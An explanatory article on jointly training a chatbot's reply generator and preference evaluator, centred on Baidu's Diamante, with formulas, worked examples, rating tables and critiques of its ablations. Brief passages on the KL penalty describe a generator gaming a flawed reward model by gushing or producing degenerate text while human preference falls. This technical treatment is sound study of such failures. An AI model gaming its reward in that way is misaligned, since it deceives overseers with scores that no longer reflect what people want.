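# Joint training of a response generator and a response evaluator in open-domain dialogue

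## What do a response generator and a response evaluator do, and why train them together?

Open-domain dialogue, also called chit-chat, is conversation on any topic with no task to complete. A chatbot's response generator writes replies to what the other person has just said. Many chatbots also choose between several possible replies, using a response evaluator. The evaluator takes in the conversation and a candidate reply and returns a preference score, a single number that should be higher for replies people would rather receive. Engineers can train the two as separate models, but joint training teaches both skills in the same run, often to a single network. Diamante, a Chinese chatbot that Lu, Bao and colleagues at Baidu described in *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (2022), was trained this way.

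Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I adopted a dog yesterday and she has been under the sofa ever since." The chatbot might give a flat reply ("That's nice."), a curious reply ("Poor thing. Has she come out to eat yet?") or a gushing reply ("Wow, amazing! You are such a kind person! Tell me everything!"). Most people would presumably want the curious reply, but training a chatbot on a large collection of recorded conversations is not enough to make it pick that one.

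### Why the likeliest reply can be a poor one

A generator is a language model: a network that reads some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. To train the network, engineers take conversations that people have already had and adjust the network's weights so that the recorded replies become more probable. The quantity they minimise is the negative log-likelihood:

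$$L_{\text{NLL}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid c) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far, *r* is the recorded reply, *r<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th token and θ denotes the network's weights. If the recorded reply to the dog message is the curious one, and the network gives it a probability of one in 100,000, the loss is 11.5. If the recorded reply is "That's nice.", with a probability of one in 100, the loss is 4.6. Training lowers the loss in either case, and the formula doesn't account for whether the person with the dog liked the reply.

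Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) showed what this can lead to in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and then searched for its most probable answers. For "what is your name?" the top answer was "I don't know.", with an average log-likelihood of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert." The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45 per cent of the sentences in their data, but that is a lot for one phrase in such a varied collection. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies are all dull in the same way, while interesting ones differ from each other. A hundred people who want to be kind about the dog will ask a hundred different questions, so each question gets only a small part of the probability, while "That's nice." gets its full share as a single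 reply.

Part of the problem is how programs pick text from a trained model. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a story, they got the name of a Mexican university over and over. Drawing each token at random from the full distribution also produced bad text, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together have a real chance of being picked. They proposed sampling only from the more probable tokens at each step. They also found that human writing is not the most probable text under the model.

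So a generator trained on likelihood can produce the curious reply, if the program samples sensibly, but it has no means of identifying that reply as the better one afterwards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) raises a related problem with summaries, that the likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. The training data can also differ from the intended use. Lu and colleagues started from a model trained on social-media comments, which are public group discussion, and even a perfect imitation of those comments would seem odd in a private chat.

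### Learning from people's choices

Training an evaluator requires a record of what people like. The simplest is a preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same conversation and a note of which one a person preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI switched to comparisons after trying marks out of ten, which look more informative. They switched because good labellers used the scale differently and their marks drifted as the model's output changed.

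The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let *s(c, y)* be the score of reply *y* in conversation *c*. The probability that a person prefers *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>* is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(s(c, y_w) - s(c, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

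and the loss for one recorded choice is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(c, y_w) - s(c, y_l)\big)$$

If the evaluator gives the curious reply 2.0 and the flat reply 0.5, the predicted chance that a person picks the curious one is 82 per cent. If the person picks it, the loss is 0.20. If the person picks the flat one, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the two scores closer together. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A score of 2.0 on its own therefore does not show that a reply is good.

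The evaluator is usually also a language model. Engineers take a pretrained one, remove the final layer that predicts the next token, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. The remaining layers can be the same as the generator's, which makes it tempting to use one network for both.

The question that people answer matters as much as the formula. In *LaMDA*, a paper about Google's chatbot of that name, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had people rate whether a reply made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation and whether it was interesting. Making sense is easy to achieve on its own. GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", scores 70 per cent on that measure. An evaluator trained only to judge whether replies make sense would barely penalise a bland reply such as "That's nice."

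### Two uses for a score

The simpler use is reranking, also called best-of-*n*, which samples several replies, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one without changing the generator's weights. If the flat reply scores 0.5, the curious one 2.0 and the gushing one, say, 1.1, the user sees the curious reply. Reranking can only choose from what the generator has produced, though. Li and colleagues, who reranked replies by how well each one predicted the message before it, noted that the method depends on a sufficiently varied list. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *DIRECTOR* that some of the candidates have to be good already.

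Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes a reply, the evaluator (in this role, a reward model) scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Nobody has to supply a recorded answer. But the training now favours whatever the reward model scores highly, mistakes included, so the standard recipe subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues maximised

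$$R(c, y) = s(c, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\rho(y \mid c)}$$

where π is the generator in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the price of drift. Averaged over the generator's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Suppose the reward model overrates exclamation marks and scores the gushing reply at 2.3 and the curious one at 2.0. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the gushing reply every time. With it, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid c)\,e^{s(c,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model gave the curious reply a probability of one in 100,000 and the gushing reply one in ten million, then at β = 0.1 the curious reply is about five times as likely as the gushing one, despite its lower score. At β = 0.05, the gushing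 reply is about four times as likely as the curious one. The penalty helps only because the gushing reply was rare under the starting model, so it would not help if the starting model already gushed.

The penalty matters a good deal in practice. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out of a test with an artificial reward for positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In open-domain dialogue, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) reports that people rated models with the penalty significantly higher than baselines without it. The penalised models kept to plausible language, but they also shifted towards cheerful and polite wording, presumably because such wording had drawn good reactions in the data. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020)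 found that models without the penalty quickly moved away from realistic language and continued to drift further from it. Even with a penalty, a generator can be overoptimised, so that its score rises while human preference for its responses falls.

### Separate, sequential and joint training

A team that wants both a generator and an evaluator can train them in three ways.

| Arrangement | Networks | What happens in training | Example |
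|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Two | Each network learns its own objective | A 300-million-parameter reranker beside a 400-million-parameter generator, one of the baselines of Arora and colleagues |
| Sequential | One | The network learns one objective, then the other | LaMDA, by Thoppilan and colleagues |
| Joint | One, or two that change together | Both objectives shape the same run | Diamante, by Lu and colleagues |

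One advantage of training the two in sequence is that the finished evaluator can clean the generator's training data. LaMDA first learned to predict people's ratings. Its developers then used those predictions to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 good ones, and trained the same model to write replies like them.

"Joint" has two meanings in this literature. In one, a single network is trained with two losses on a fixed set of human data, collected before training begins. Diamante adds a likelihood loss to a preference loss. Meta's DIRECTOR has a shared core with two output layers and minimises $L_{\text{LM}} + \gamma L_{\text{class}}$, where the second term is a classifier's loss on text labelled desirable or undesirable and $\gamma$ is its weight. The evaluator's scores do not train the generator. After training, DIRECTOR uses them to choose the next token, and Diamante uses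 them to choose between finished replies.

In the other meaning, the evaluator goes on learning while its scores train the generator. A reward model that learned from the starting model's replies soon has to score the replies of a generator that has moved on. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new human choices during the run and retraining the reward model 19 times along the way. Later systems have looked for other ways of keeping the evaluator current:

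- *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model and the generator together, with the help of rules that recognise correct answers.
- *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates, holding the new generator fixed while the reward model adapts to its replies.
- *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the generator's internal activations into the reward model.
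- *EvoRS* (2026) reconsiders the whole scoring system after every *N* updates of the generator.
- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) rewrites the scoring criteria when the rewards have stayed saturated for a while.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chit-chat, because no rule can be used to verify that a reply like "Has she come out to eat yet?" is the correct answer.

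*URPO* (2025) fits both meanings, since one model learns to write and to score within a single reinforcement-learning run. Most systems fit only one, which limits what their results can show. Diamante's results cannot show whether an evaluator that changes during training resists gaming (a rise in the score with no gain for people), because its training never rewards the generator for a high score.

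### The case for joint training, and the case against

The arguments for joint training are largely predictions. One is that the two skills draw on the same knowledge. To recognize that the curious reply suits a frightened dog, a network needs much of the knowledge it would need to write that reply. Ziegler and colleagues thought that practice at writing might improve a reward model trained on few human choices. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) relies on a similar assumption in image editing, where one output layer scores an edit and another writes a critique of it, both on a shared core. The reverse, that practice at judging should improve writing, is less obvious.

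Another argument for joint training is that it can reduce the computation needed to score replies. LaMDA has already processed the conversation and the reply by the time it scores them, so scoring takes only a few more tokens. Lu and colleagues report that Diamante needs only one. The savings depend on the alternative. In DIRECTOR's safety test, two methods that used a second model to guide each token took 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per example, compared with 0.32 for DIRECTOR. An ordinary separate reranker took only 0.25 seconds but needed extra memory to hold a second model.

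Lu and colleagues also hoped to avoid forgetting, where a network that learns two skills in turn loses some of the first while learning the second. One argument for joint training in the second sense is that the evaluator keeps up with the generator. *URPO* criticises the usual separate reward model as a "static referee".

However, the two objectives may compete. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to put the generator and the reward model in one network and could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 human choices for training the reward model, but two million episodes for training the generator. To maintain both skills, they had to repeat the human choices many times, and the reward model overfitted. This imbalance comes from reinforcement learning, so a system that fits both losses to the same fixed data may avoid it. But Arora and colleagues used fixed data, and in some experiments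 their language model still became slightly worse at predicting text. They suspected that sharing weights was the cause, and thought that larger models might not have the problem.

To avoid this, they also tried freezing the language model and training only the classifier's output layer. An independent classifier then judged 78 per cent of the replies to toxic prompts safe, down from 90 per cent with full joint training. The difference on a test of self-contradiction was under one point. At least for safety, evaluator training seems to need to update weights that the generator also uses.

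A generator and evaluator that share a network may also share errors. If the network has learned to associate exclamation marks with friendliness, it may both write an overly enthusiastic reply and score it highly, and reranking will not catch the mistake. A separate evaluator might catch more of these errors, though not if both networks start from the same pretrained model, as those of Ziegler and colleagues did.

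Sharing a network between the generator and the evaluator could make gaming less likely or more likely. Ziegler and colleagues hoped it would keep the reward model strong enough that the generator could not exploit it. But every update meant to improve the writing also changes the scoring, so a higher score for the gushing reply might reflect only a change in the evaluator.

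## How does one network learn to reply and to rank replies from the same conversations?

Diamante collects data for training both the generator and the evaluator from the same conversations. An annotator holds a conversation with the help of a chatbot that suggests replies, and corrects the suggestions where they fall short. The generator learns to imitate the reply the annotator settles on. The suggestions the annotator didn't choose are assumed to be worse replies to the same message, so each forms a preference pair with the chosen reply, and nobody has to compare or score replies as a separate task.

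### Collecting the conversations

The suggestions came from PLATO-XL, an earlier Baidu chatbot with 11 billion parameters. Bao, He and colleagues (*PLATO-XL*, 2021) trained its Chinese version on 1.2 billion examples from public social media, using only the likelihood loss. Lu and colleagues set out to improve this same model, so the network generated the losing replies in its own preference pairs.

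The annotator writes an opening line on any topic. PLATO-XL then generates seven candidate replies, and the annotator selects one unchanged, revises one, or writes a new one. PLATO-XL generates seven candidates in response to that reply, and the process repeats for at least seven rounds. Apparently one annotator supplies the lines of both speakers.

In Lu and colleagues' example, a cat owner worries because his cat eats its own hairballs. The suggestions include "My cat eats hairballs, too." and "If he eats hairballs, you can give him some hairball remedies." The annotator sends "You can give him some hairball remedies. It's not a big problem." This reply keeps the advice from the second suggestion, drops its clumsy first clause and adds reassurance.

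The 147 annotators produced 6,838 conversations containing 98,115 utterances. They used one of PLATO-XL's seven suggestions unchanged for 18 per cent of the utterances, revised one for 41 per cent and wrote their own for the other 41 per cent. Experts then reviewed every conversation and removed it if any of them objected. Lu and colleagues believe this is the first Chinese chit-chat dataset of annotated conversations between humans, although PLATO-XL drafted 59 per cent of the utterances.

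### Two losses on one network

Each training example has four parts: the conversation $c$, the annotator's final reply $r_H$, one of PLATO-XL's suggestions $r_M$, and a reply $r_R$ drawn at random from the rest of the dataset. Lu and colleagues assume the ranking $r_H > r_M > r_R$. They acknowledge that the random reply is the worst only "in most cases", since a generic reply like "Haha, me too!" could fit almost any conversation.

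The likelihood loss applies only to the annotator's reply. The preference loss takes the Bradley–Terry loss for each of the three possible pairs and averages them:

$$L_{\text{PE}} = -\frac{1}{3}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(c,r_H)-s(c,r_M)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s(c,r_H)-s(c,r_R)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s(c,r_M)-s(c,r_R)\big)\Big]$$

If the network gives the annotator's hairball reply a score of 2, the suggestion "My cat eats hairballs, too." a score of 1, and a random line about hot pot a score of −1, the gaps are 1, 3 and 2. The three terms are then 0.313, 0.049 and 0.127, and their average, the loss, is about 0.163. If the first two scores are swapped, so that the suggestion ranks highest, the gaps become −1, 2 and 3, and the loss rises to about 0.496. The misordered pair accounts for 88 per cent of that loss, so training mostly corrects that pair. A network that gives all three replies the same score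 has a loss of 0.693.

Starting from equal scores, training raises the human reply's score and lowers the random reply's score by the same amount. It pushes the suggestion's score down because the suggestion should rank below the human reply, and up by an equal amount because it should rank above the random one. These two pushes cancel, so the suggestion ends up in the middle as the other two scores move away from it.

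The suggestion makes the task harder than random replies alone would. *PLATO-2* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020) trained the evaluator of an earlier Baidu chatbot to distinguish the real reply to a message from a random one. That teaches an evaluator to recognise whether a reply fits the conversation, but not to mark down a bland reply that fits.

The total loss is the plain sum of the two:

$$L = L_{\text{NLL}} + L_{\text{PE}}$$

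The likelihood and preference losses are added without weights, which does not give them equal influence. The likelihood loss, as Lu and colleagues write it, is a sum over the tokens of a reply. For a 14-token reply in which the network gives each token a probability of one in ten, the likelihood loss is 32, while the preference loss starts near 0.69. If the program averages over tokens instead, as many do, the likelihood loss is 2.3. Lu and colleagues report no runs with other weights, so it is hard to know whether the plain sum is a good balance or just the first one they tried.

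PLATO-XL's generator and evaluator share all 72 of its transformer blocks, the repeated layers that make up nearly all of the network. When the network processes a reply, each token can draw on the whole conversation and on the reply's earlier tokens. To score the reply, the network processes one more token placed after it, which can therefore draw on the conversation and the entire reply. A single fully connected layer then turns the output for that token into a number.

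Joint training is a short, light adjustment to a model that could already hold a conversation. Lu and colleagues go through the data five times. On each pass, they draw a new suggestion and a new random reply for every message, so they use at most five of its seven suggestions. They draw again if the suggestion is identical to the annotator's reply. With 168 examples in a batch, the run takes roughly 2,300 updates on eight graphics processors. Bao and colleagues had used 256 processors to train PLATO-XL, at a peak learning rate 40 times as high.

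To reply, Diamante generates 20 candidates, picking each token at random from the ten most likely. It then gives each candidate a preference score and returns the one with the highest.

### How people rated the result

Lu and colleagues ran three main tests. In the static test, each model wrote one reply to each of 100 conversations from the test set. In self-chat, each model played both speakers for five rounds, starting from 50 openings. In the human-bot test, Baidu's data specialists talked to each chatbot about 20 topics for 7 to 14 rounds. Three crowd workers then rated every sample without seeing the model's name, and the majority decided the score.

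The raters used a scale from 0 to 2. For engagingness, 0 means the rater doesn't want to talk to this speaker, 1 means the speaker is a bit boring but tolerable, and 2 means the rater would like a long conversation.

| Test | Speaker | Coherence | Informativeness | Safety | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | PLATO-XL | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| Static | Annotators' replies | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.92 | 1.83 |
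| Static | Diamante | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| Self-chat | CDial-GPT | 0.484 | 0.400 | 0.660 | 0.140 |
| Self-chat | EVA 2.0 | 1.508 | 1.352 | 1.764 | 0.960 |
| Self-chat | PLATO-XL | 1.788 | 1.624 | 1.788 | 1.240 |
| Self-chat | Diamante | 1.948 | 1.920 | 1.988 | 1.860 |
| Human-bot | XiaoIce | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| Human-bot | Xiao AI | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 1.20 |
| Human-bot | Tmall Genie | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 1.25 |
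| Human-bot | Siri | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| Human-bot | Diamante | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 1.90 |

CDial-GPT and EVA 2.0 are Chinese research models with 104 million and 2.8 billion parameters, respectively. The four competing systems in the human-bot test are commercial assistants. Agreement between raters was moderate in all three tests. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.433 for the static test, 0.468 for self-chat and 0.424 for the human-bot test.

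Diamante scored higher than the annotators' replies in the static test, which is surprising for a model that learned from such replies. It had the higher engagingness score in 14 of the 100 cases, but its total lead was only 10 points, so it must have lost at least four points elsewhere. Lu and colleagues suggest that annotators find it hard to be interesting in every turn of a long conversation, and that the preference score helps Diamante choose good replies. Diamante also generated 20 candidates for each reply.

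The main result is that engagingness in self-chat rose by 50 per cent, from 1.240 to 1.860. That percentage depends on where the scale begins. If the raters had used 1 to 3 instead of 0 to 2, the same judgements would have given a rise of 28 per cent, from 2.24 to 2.86. The difference of 0.62 is easier to interpret, since it is equivalent to more than half of the conversations moving up by one grade.

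PLATO-XL's starting score of 1.240 is also odd. Bao and colleagues had tested its Chinese self-chats with the same scale, 50 conversations and three raters for each, and reported an engagingness score of 1.940, higher than Diamante's 1.860. A model that starts at 1.940 could gain at most 3 per cent. Lu and colleagues do not explain the drop. The openings may have differed, or the raters may have become stricter after seeing better chatbots. CDial-GPT's score also fell, from 0.460 to 0.140, which fits the second explanation. Either way, the scores are only comparable between models in the same study.

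In the human-bot test, which has no results for PLATO-XL, Diamante beat the best commercial assistant by 0.65 points on engagingness. But in the earlier study, PLATO-XL beat the best commercial system tested by 0.55, with no evaluator and none of the Diamante data. Much of Diamante's lead over Siri and the other commercial assistants may therefore come from PLATO-XL itself.

Lu and colleagues also include two self-chats that begin with a question about favourite food. Diamante's two speakers compare hot-pot ingredients and dipping sauces, while PLATO-XL's speakers ask who is paying and then joke about poisoning each other. The Diamante example is hand-picked, and some people might prefer PLATO-XL's chat, but the contrast illustrates the difference between friendly chat and the banter of strangers on social media.

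### A smaller model and hostile prompts

Lu and colleagues tested whether the method works outside PLATO-XL by applying it to CDial-GPT, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters. In self-chat, CDial-GPT's engagingness rose from 0.140 to 0.480, its coherence from 0.484 to 0.968 and its informativeness from 0.400 to 0.960. Despite these large gains, it still scored well below PLATO-XL without the method. An engagingness rating of 0.480 means that raters still didn't want to talk to it in at least half of the conversations.

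Its safety score also rose, from 0.660 to 1.368, but that score partly depends on coherence. Raters must give a reply 0 for safety if it scores 0 for coherence, even if the reply is harmless, so a model can raise its safety score by staying on topic. The same rule applies to informativeness. Because the scores in the table are linked in this way, gains in all four are weaker evidence than four independent gains would be.

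A second experiment tested safety more directly. Annotators talked to PLATO-XL about sensitive topics, such as self-harm, discrimination and conspiracy theories, until it gave an unsafe reply, and then rewrote the reply to make it safe. This produced 1,000 conversations, each with one unsafe and one safe reply. Diamante's preference score ranked the safe reply first in 80.7 per cent of them. PLATO-XL's generation probability did so in 2.7 per cent, whereas random ranking would average 50 per cent. PLATO-XL's result is so low because it generated the unsafe replies itself, and a model tends to assign high probability to replies it generates. Diamante may have had an advantage, since people wrote all the safe replies and it was trained to rank human replies above PLATO-XL's.

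Crowd workers then judged the models' replies to 100 of these conversations, and rated 76 per cent of Diamante's replies safe and none of PLATO-XL's. PLATO-XL's score was almost guaranteed to be zero, because the annotators had collected only conversations in which it failed. Diamante's score is more informative, because the model had seen few examples of what to avoid. Its training conversations avoided sensitive topics, and fewer than 1 per cent of the suggestions shown to annotators were potentially unsafe. However, Lu and colleagues did not run this test on a version trained on the new data without joint training, so the improvement could come from the data alone.

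### Data, joint training or reranking?

The self-chat test did include such a version, which started from PLATO-XL and was trained on the Diamante conversations with the likelihood loss alone. Its engagingness score was 1.600, compared with 1.240 for PLATO-XL and 1.860 for the full system. The data therefore accounts for 0.36 of the gain and joint training for the other 0.26. Over 50 conversations, a gain of 0.26 is equivalent to 13 conversations each scoring one grade higher.

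The other scores moved less. Informativeness rose from 1.624 to 1.820 with the data and to 1.920 with joint training, and safety rose from 1.788 to 1.908 and then to 1.988. Coherence rose from 1.788 to 1.912 with the data but only to 1.948 with joint training, and Lu and colleagues do not list it among the qualities that suffer without joint training. This pattern makes sense if PLATO-XL's replies were already mostly on topic and had more room to become interesting.

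The last step, however, changes both the training and the way replies are selected. A model trained with only the likelihood loss has no preference score, so its candidate replies were ranked by generation probability, while the jointly trained model's were ranked by preference score. The 0.26 gain could come from better generation, better selection, or both.

Choosing by probability is also a weak baseline. Bao and colleagues, also at Baidu, had warned two years earlier in their work on PLATO-2 that ranking replies by likelihood favours safe, generic ones. The comparison model used this method, so some of the gain may come simply from dropping it. A version that picked one of its 20 replies at random would have helped to measure this.

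There are four combinations of training and choosing, and the ablation (a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes) covers two of them:

| Training | Choosing by probability | Choosing by preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss only | 1.600 | No result; needs a separate evaluator |
| Both losses | No result | 1.860 |

Filling the empty cell at the bottom left would show whether learning to rank replies makes the network write better ones, and filling the one at the top right would show whether the evaluator has to share a network with the generator. If a separate evaluator trained on the same preference pairs also brought the score to about 1.86, the benefit would come from reranking, and joint training would mainly be a more efficient way to get it.

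Better choosing seems the likelier source of most of the gain, because the preference score is much better at it. Lu and colleagues took conversations from the test set and mixed each annotator's reply with the seven suggestions the annotator had seen. They then compared how well the two methods picked out the annotator's reply:

| Method | Annotator's reply ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
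| Preference score, after joint training | 54.4% | 0.693 |
| Generation probability, without joint training | 11.2% | 0.295 |
| Random order of eight replies | 12.5% | about 0.34 |

The mean reciprocal rank averages a score that is 1 when the annotator's reply comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on. The generation probability, which Lu and colleagues describe as almost random, is slightly worse than random on both measures, presumably because PLATO-XL wrote the suggestions by choosing likely tokens, while people chose their words for other reasons.

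The preference score is far better than either, but the test is easier than real use in one respect, because it includes a human reply to find, whereas in a live chat the model writes all 20 replies. The network gets pairs in which a person preferred one of the model's replies to another only from the 18 per cent of utterances that annotators selected unchanged.

In two further comparisons, crowd workers chose directly between models with and without joint training. In the first, both models were trained on the Diamante data, and the workers compared whole self-chat conversations. They preferred the jointly trained model in 74 per cent of cases and the other in 4 per cent, with 22 per cent ties. This result is more striking than the difference between scores of 1.600 and 1.860, perhaps because two conversations can both deserve a score of 2 even when one is clearly better.

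The second comparison used DuSinc, another Chinese dialogue dataset. DuSinc does not record people's choices between suggested replies, so Lu and colleagues generated replies with PLATO-XL and assumed that the human reply was always better. On 100 test conversations, workers preferred the jointly trained model's reply in 39 per cent of cases and the other model's in 9 per cent, and the remaining 52 per cent were ties. The method therefore seems to work even when the preferences are only assumed, so it could be applied to any collection of human conversations without paying people to choose between replies.

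The smaller margin on DuSinc does not show that assumed preferences are worse than real ones, because workers judged single replies on DuSinc and whole conversations in the Diamante comparison. Two single replies are more likely to tie, while small differences can add up over five rounds. In both comparisons, the jointly trained model also appears to choose replies by preference score and the other model by probability, so the original problem remains.

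Baidu already had a design with a separate evaluator that could have been used for the missing test. PLATO-2 used different networks for its generator and its evaluator, and Bao and colleagues argued that this spared both from "multi-task disturbance". They did not isolate the evaluator's effect either, because they compared the finished system with PLATO-2's first-stage generator, and the finished system had a more advanced generator as well as the evaluator. Raters compared 50 pairs of self-chats and preferred the finished system on engagingness 16 times and the first-stage model 3 times, with 31 ties.

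Lu and colleagues could fill the bottom-left cell for Diamante without new training. They would only need to have the finished model choose replies by probability and have raters grade another 50 self-chats. This would be harder for other researchers. Diamante's data and code are public, but it starts from the Chinese PLATO-XL, and Bao and colleagues released only the English version with their paper.

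## Is learning both at once better than learning them separately or in turn?

A fair test would vary only whether the generator and the evaluator learn together, keeping the data, the size of the networks and the way of choosing replies fixed. Diamante's ablation changed both the training and the way of choosing replies. Other studies come closer to a fair test. In these, joint training has a clear lead on replies to toxic messages, but it leads the nearest comparable method by less than two percentage points on self-contradiction and in conversations with people.

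### A separate evaluator, used in two ways

Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, trained the generator and the evaluators separately. They used conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Alexa users talked to chatbots built by competing teams. For about 160,000 turns, annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply: whether it was comprehensible, whether it was on topic, whether it was interesting, and whether they wanted to continue the conversation. The evaluators learned to predict these answers.

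The evaluators were not very good at predicting annotators' judgments. Annotators found only 16 per cent of the replies interesting, so always answering "no" would be right 84 per cent of the time, while the trained evaluator was right 83 per cent of the time. It did somewhat better at judging whether a reply was on topic, where it was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "no". When annotators gave 2,000 replies a combined mark out of five for coherence and engagement, the evaluators' scores correlated with those marks at 0.2 to 0.4.

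Yi and colleagues then used the evaluators to improve a generator in two ways, one of which was reranking. The generator proposed 15 replies, and a small extra network combined the four evaluator scores for each into one number. This network learned from pairs of candidates, in which the winner was the one with the higher BLEU score, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. The reference was the competition chatbot's actual reply. Although the four scores came from human judgements, the network therefore learned how to combine them from similarity to another chatbot's replies.

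The other way was to put the evaluators into the generator's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{NLL}} - \lambda\, E(c, \hat r)$$

Here $E$ is the sum of the four evaluator scores for the generator's own reply $\hat r$ in conversation $c$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $E$, which Yi and colleagues set to 10. Training requires calculating how a tiny change in the generator's weights would change the score, but a tiny change usually leaves the chosen words, and so the score, unchanged. They therefore gave the evaluators a blend of words. If the generator gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.3, the evaluators receive a vector that is 70 per cent "dog" and 30 per cent "cat". Only the generator learns during this stage because the evaluators' weights are frozen.

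Four annotators rated 250 interactions on a scale from 1 to 5. Their engagement ratings fill all four cells of the kind of table that Diamante's ablation left half empty:

| Generator's training | Most probable reply | Reranked reply |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss only | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Likelihood loss and evaluator scores | 1.87 | 2.31 |

Reranking raised engagement by 0.36 with the original generator and by 0.44 with the retrained one. Retraining raised engagement by 0.07 without reranking, which could easily be chance with 250 interactions, and by 0.15 with reranking. Coherence rose less, from 2.34 for the original system to 2.55 for the full system. So most of the benefit came from choosing better replies, which fits the suspicion that Diamante's gain also comes mostly from reranking.

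However, the reranker combined the four evaluator scores using a learned rule, while the training loss just added them. The evaluators were also trained on real sentences, so they may be unreliable on blends of words. A better way of training the generator against the same evaluators might have helped more.

A separate evaluator is also easier to reuse with a new generator than one that shares its weights with the original generator. Yi and colleagues trained a new generator on nine million Reddit comments and their replies, and reused the Alexa evaluators with it. They trained only a small new network to combine the evaluators' scores, and didn't have to annotate any Reddit comments. Reranking raised the BLEU score from 3.9 to 7.9.

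### Two networks that learn in turns

In *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2022) train the evaluator along with the generator. Their method, JGR, uses a pretrained BART as the generator and a pretrained RoBERTa as the evaluator, which they call a ranker. The method is joint in that both networks change during the run, although they share no weights.

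The generator first learns from recorded text with the ordinary likelihood loss. After that, the two networks alternate. In the ranker's turn, the generator samples several candidates for each input, and the program compares each candidate with the recorded answer using a measure such as BLEU. The closest match becomes the positive example $y^+$, and a few of the poorest matches become the negative examples $Y^-$. The ranker's loss is

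$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + \sum_{y^- \in Y^-} e^{s(y^-)}}$$

where $s$ is the ranker's score. With a single negative example, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. The difference from Diamante lies in who picks the winner: a formula for word overlap does it here, and a person does it there.

When the generator is trained, each sampled candidate's reward is its match with the recorded answer plus the ranker's score. The program subtracts the average reward for that input's candidates, so that only better-than-average candidates become more probable. Suppose three replies have matches of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 and ranker scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.1. Their rewards are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1, with an average of 0.8. Training makes the first reply more probable and the third less probable, and leaves the second alone. The total loss still includes the likelihood loss on the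 recorded answer, which helps keep the generator from drifting too far from human text.

Shen and colleagues tested JGR on PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, as well as on summaries and question writing:

| System | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, likelihood loss only | 40.0 | 8.0 |
| JGR's generator alone | 43.2 | 6.2 |
| JGR's generator with reranking | 43.5 | 8.0 |

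BLEU-2 measures overlap with the recorded reply in words and word pairs, and Distinct-2 measures how varied the word pairs are across all of a system's replies. Nearly all of the improvement in BLEU-2 appears before any reranking, the opposite of what Yi and colleagues found for engagement. The ranker's feedback therefore seems to have improved the generator even when it is used without reranking. However, the generator's replies also became less varied, which is a bad sign in chit-chat, where dull replies were the original problem. Reranking was needed to restore the lost variety.

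BLEU is also a poor measure of what people like. If the recorded reply to the message about the frightened dog is "Has she come out to eat yet?", then "Has she come out yet?" matches it well and "Poor thing, is the house very noisy?" barely matches it, although the dog's owner might be equally happy with either. JGR's ranker learns to reward the first and not the second. Its PersonaChat results show that a generator and a ranker can improve each other on overlap with recorded replies, but overlap is a weak measure of how engaging replies are. And since BART had no ranker, comparing JGR with it doesn't separate the effect of having a ranker from the effect of training the ranker alongside the generator.

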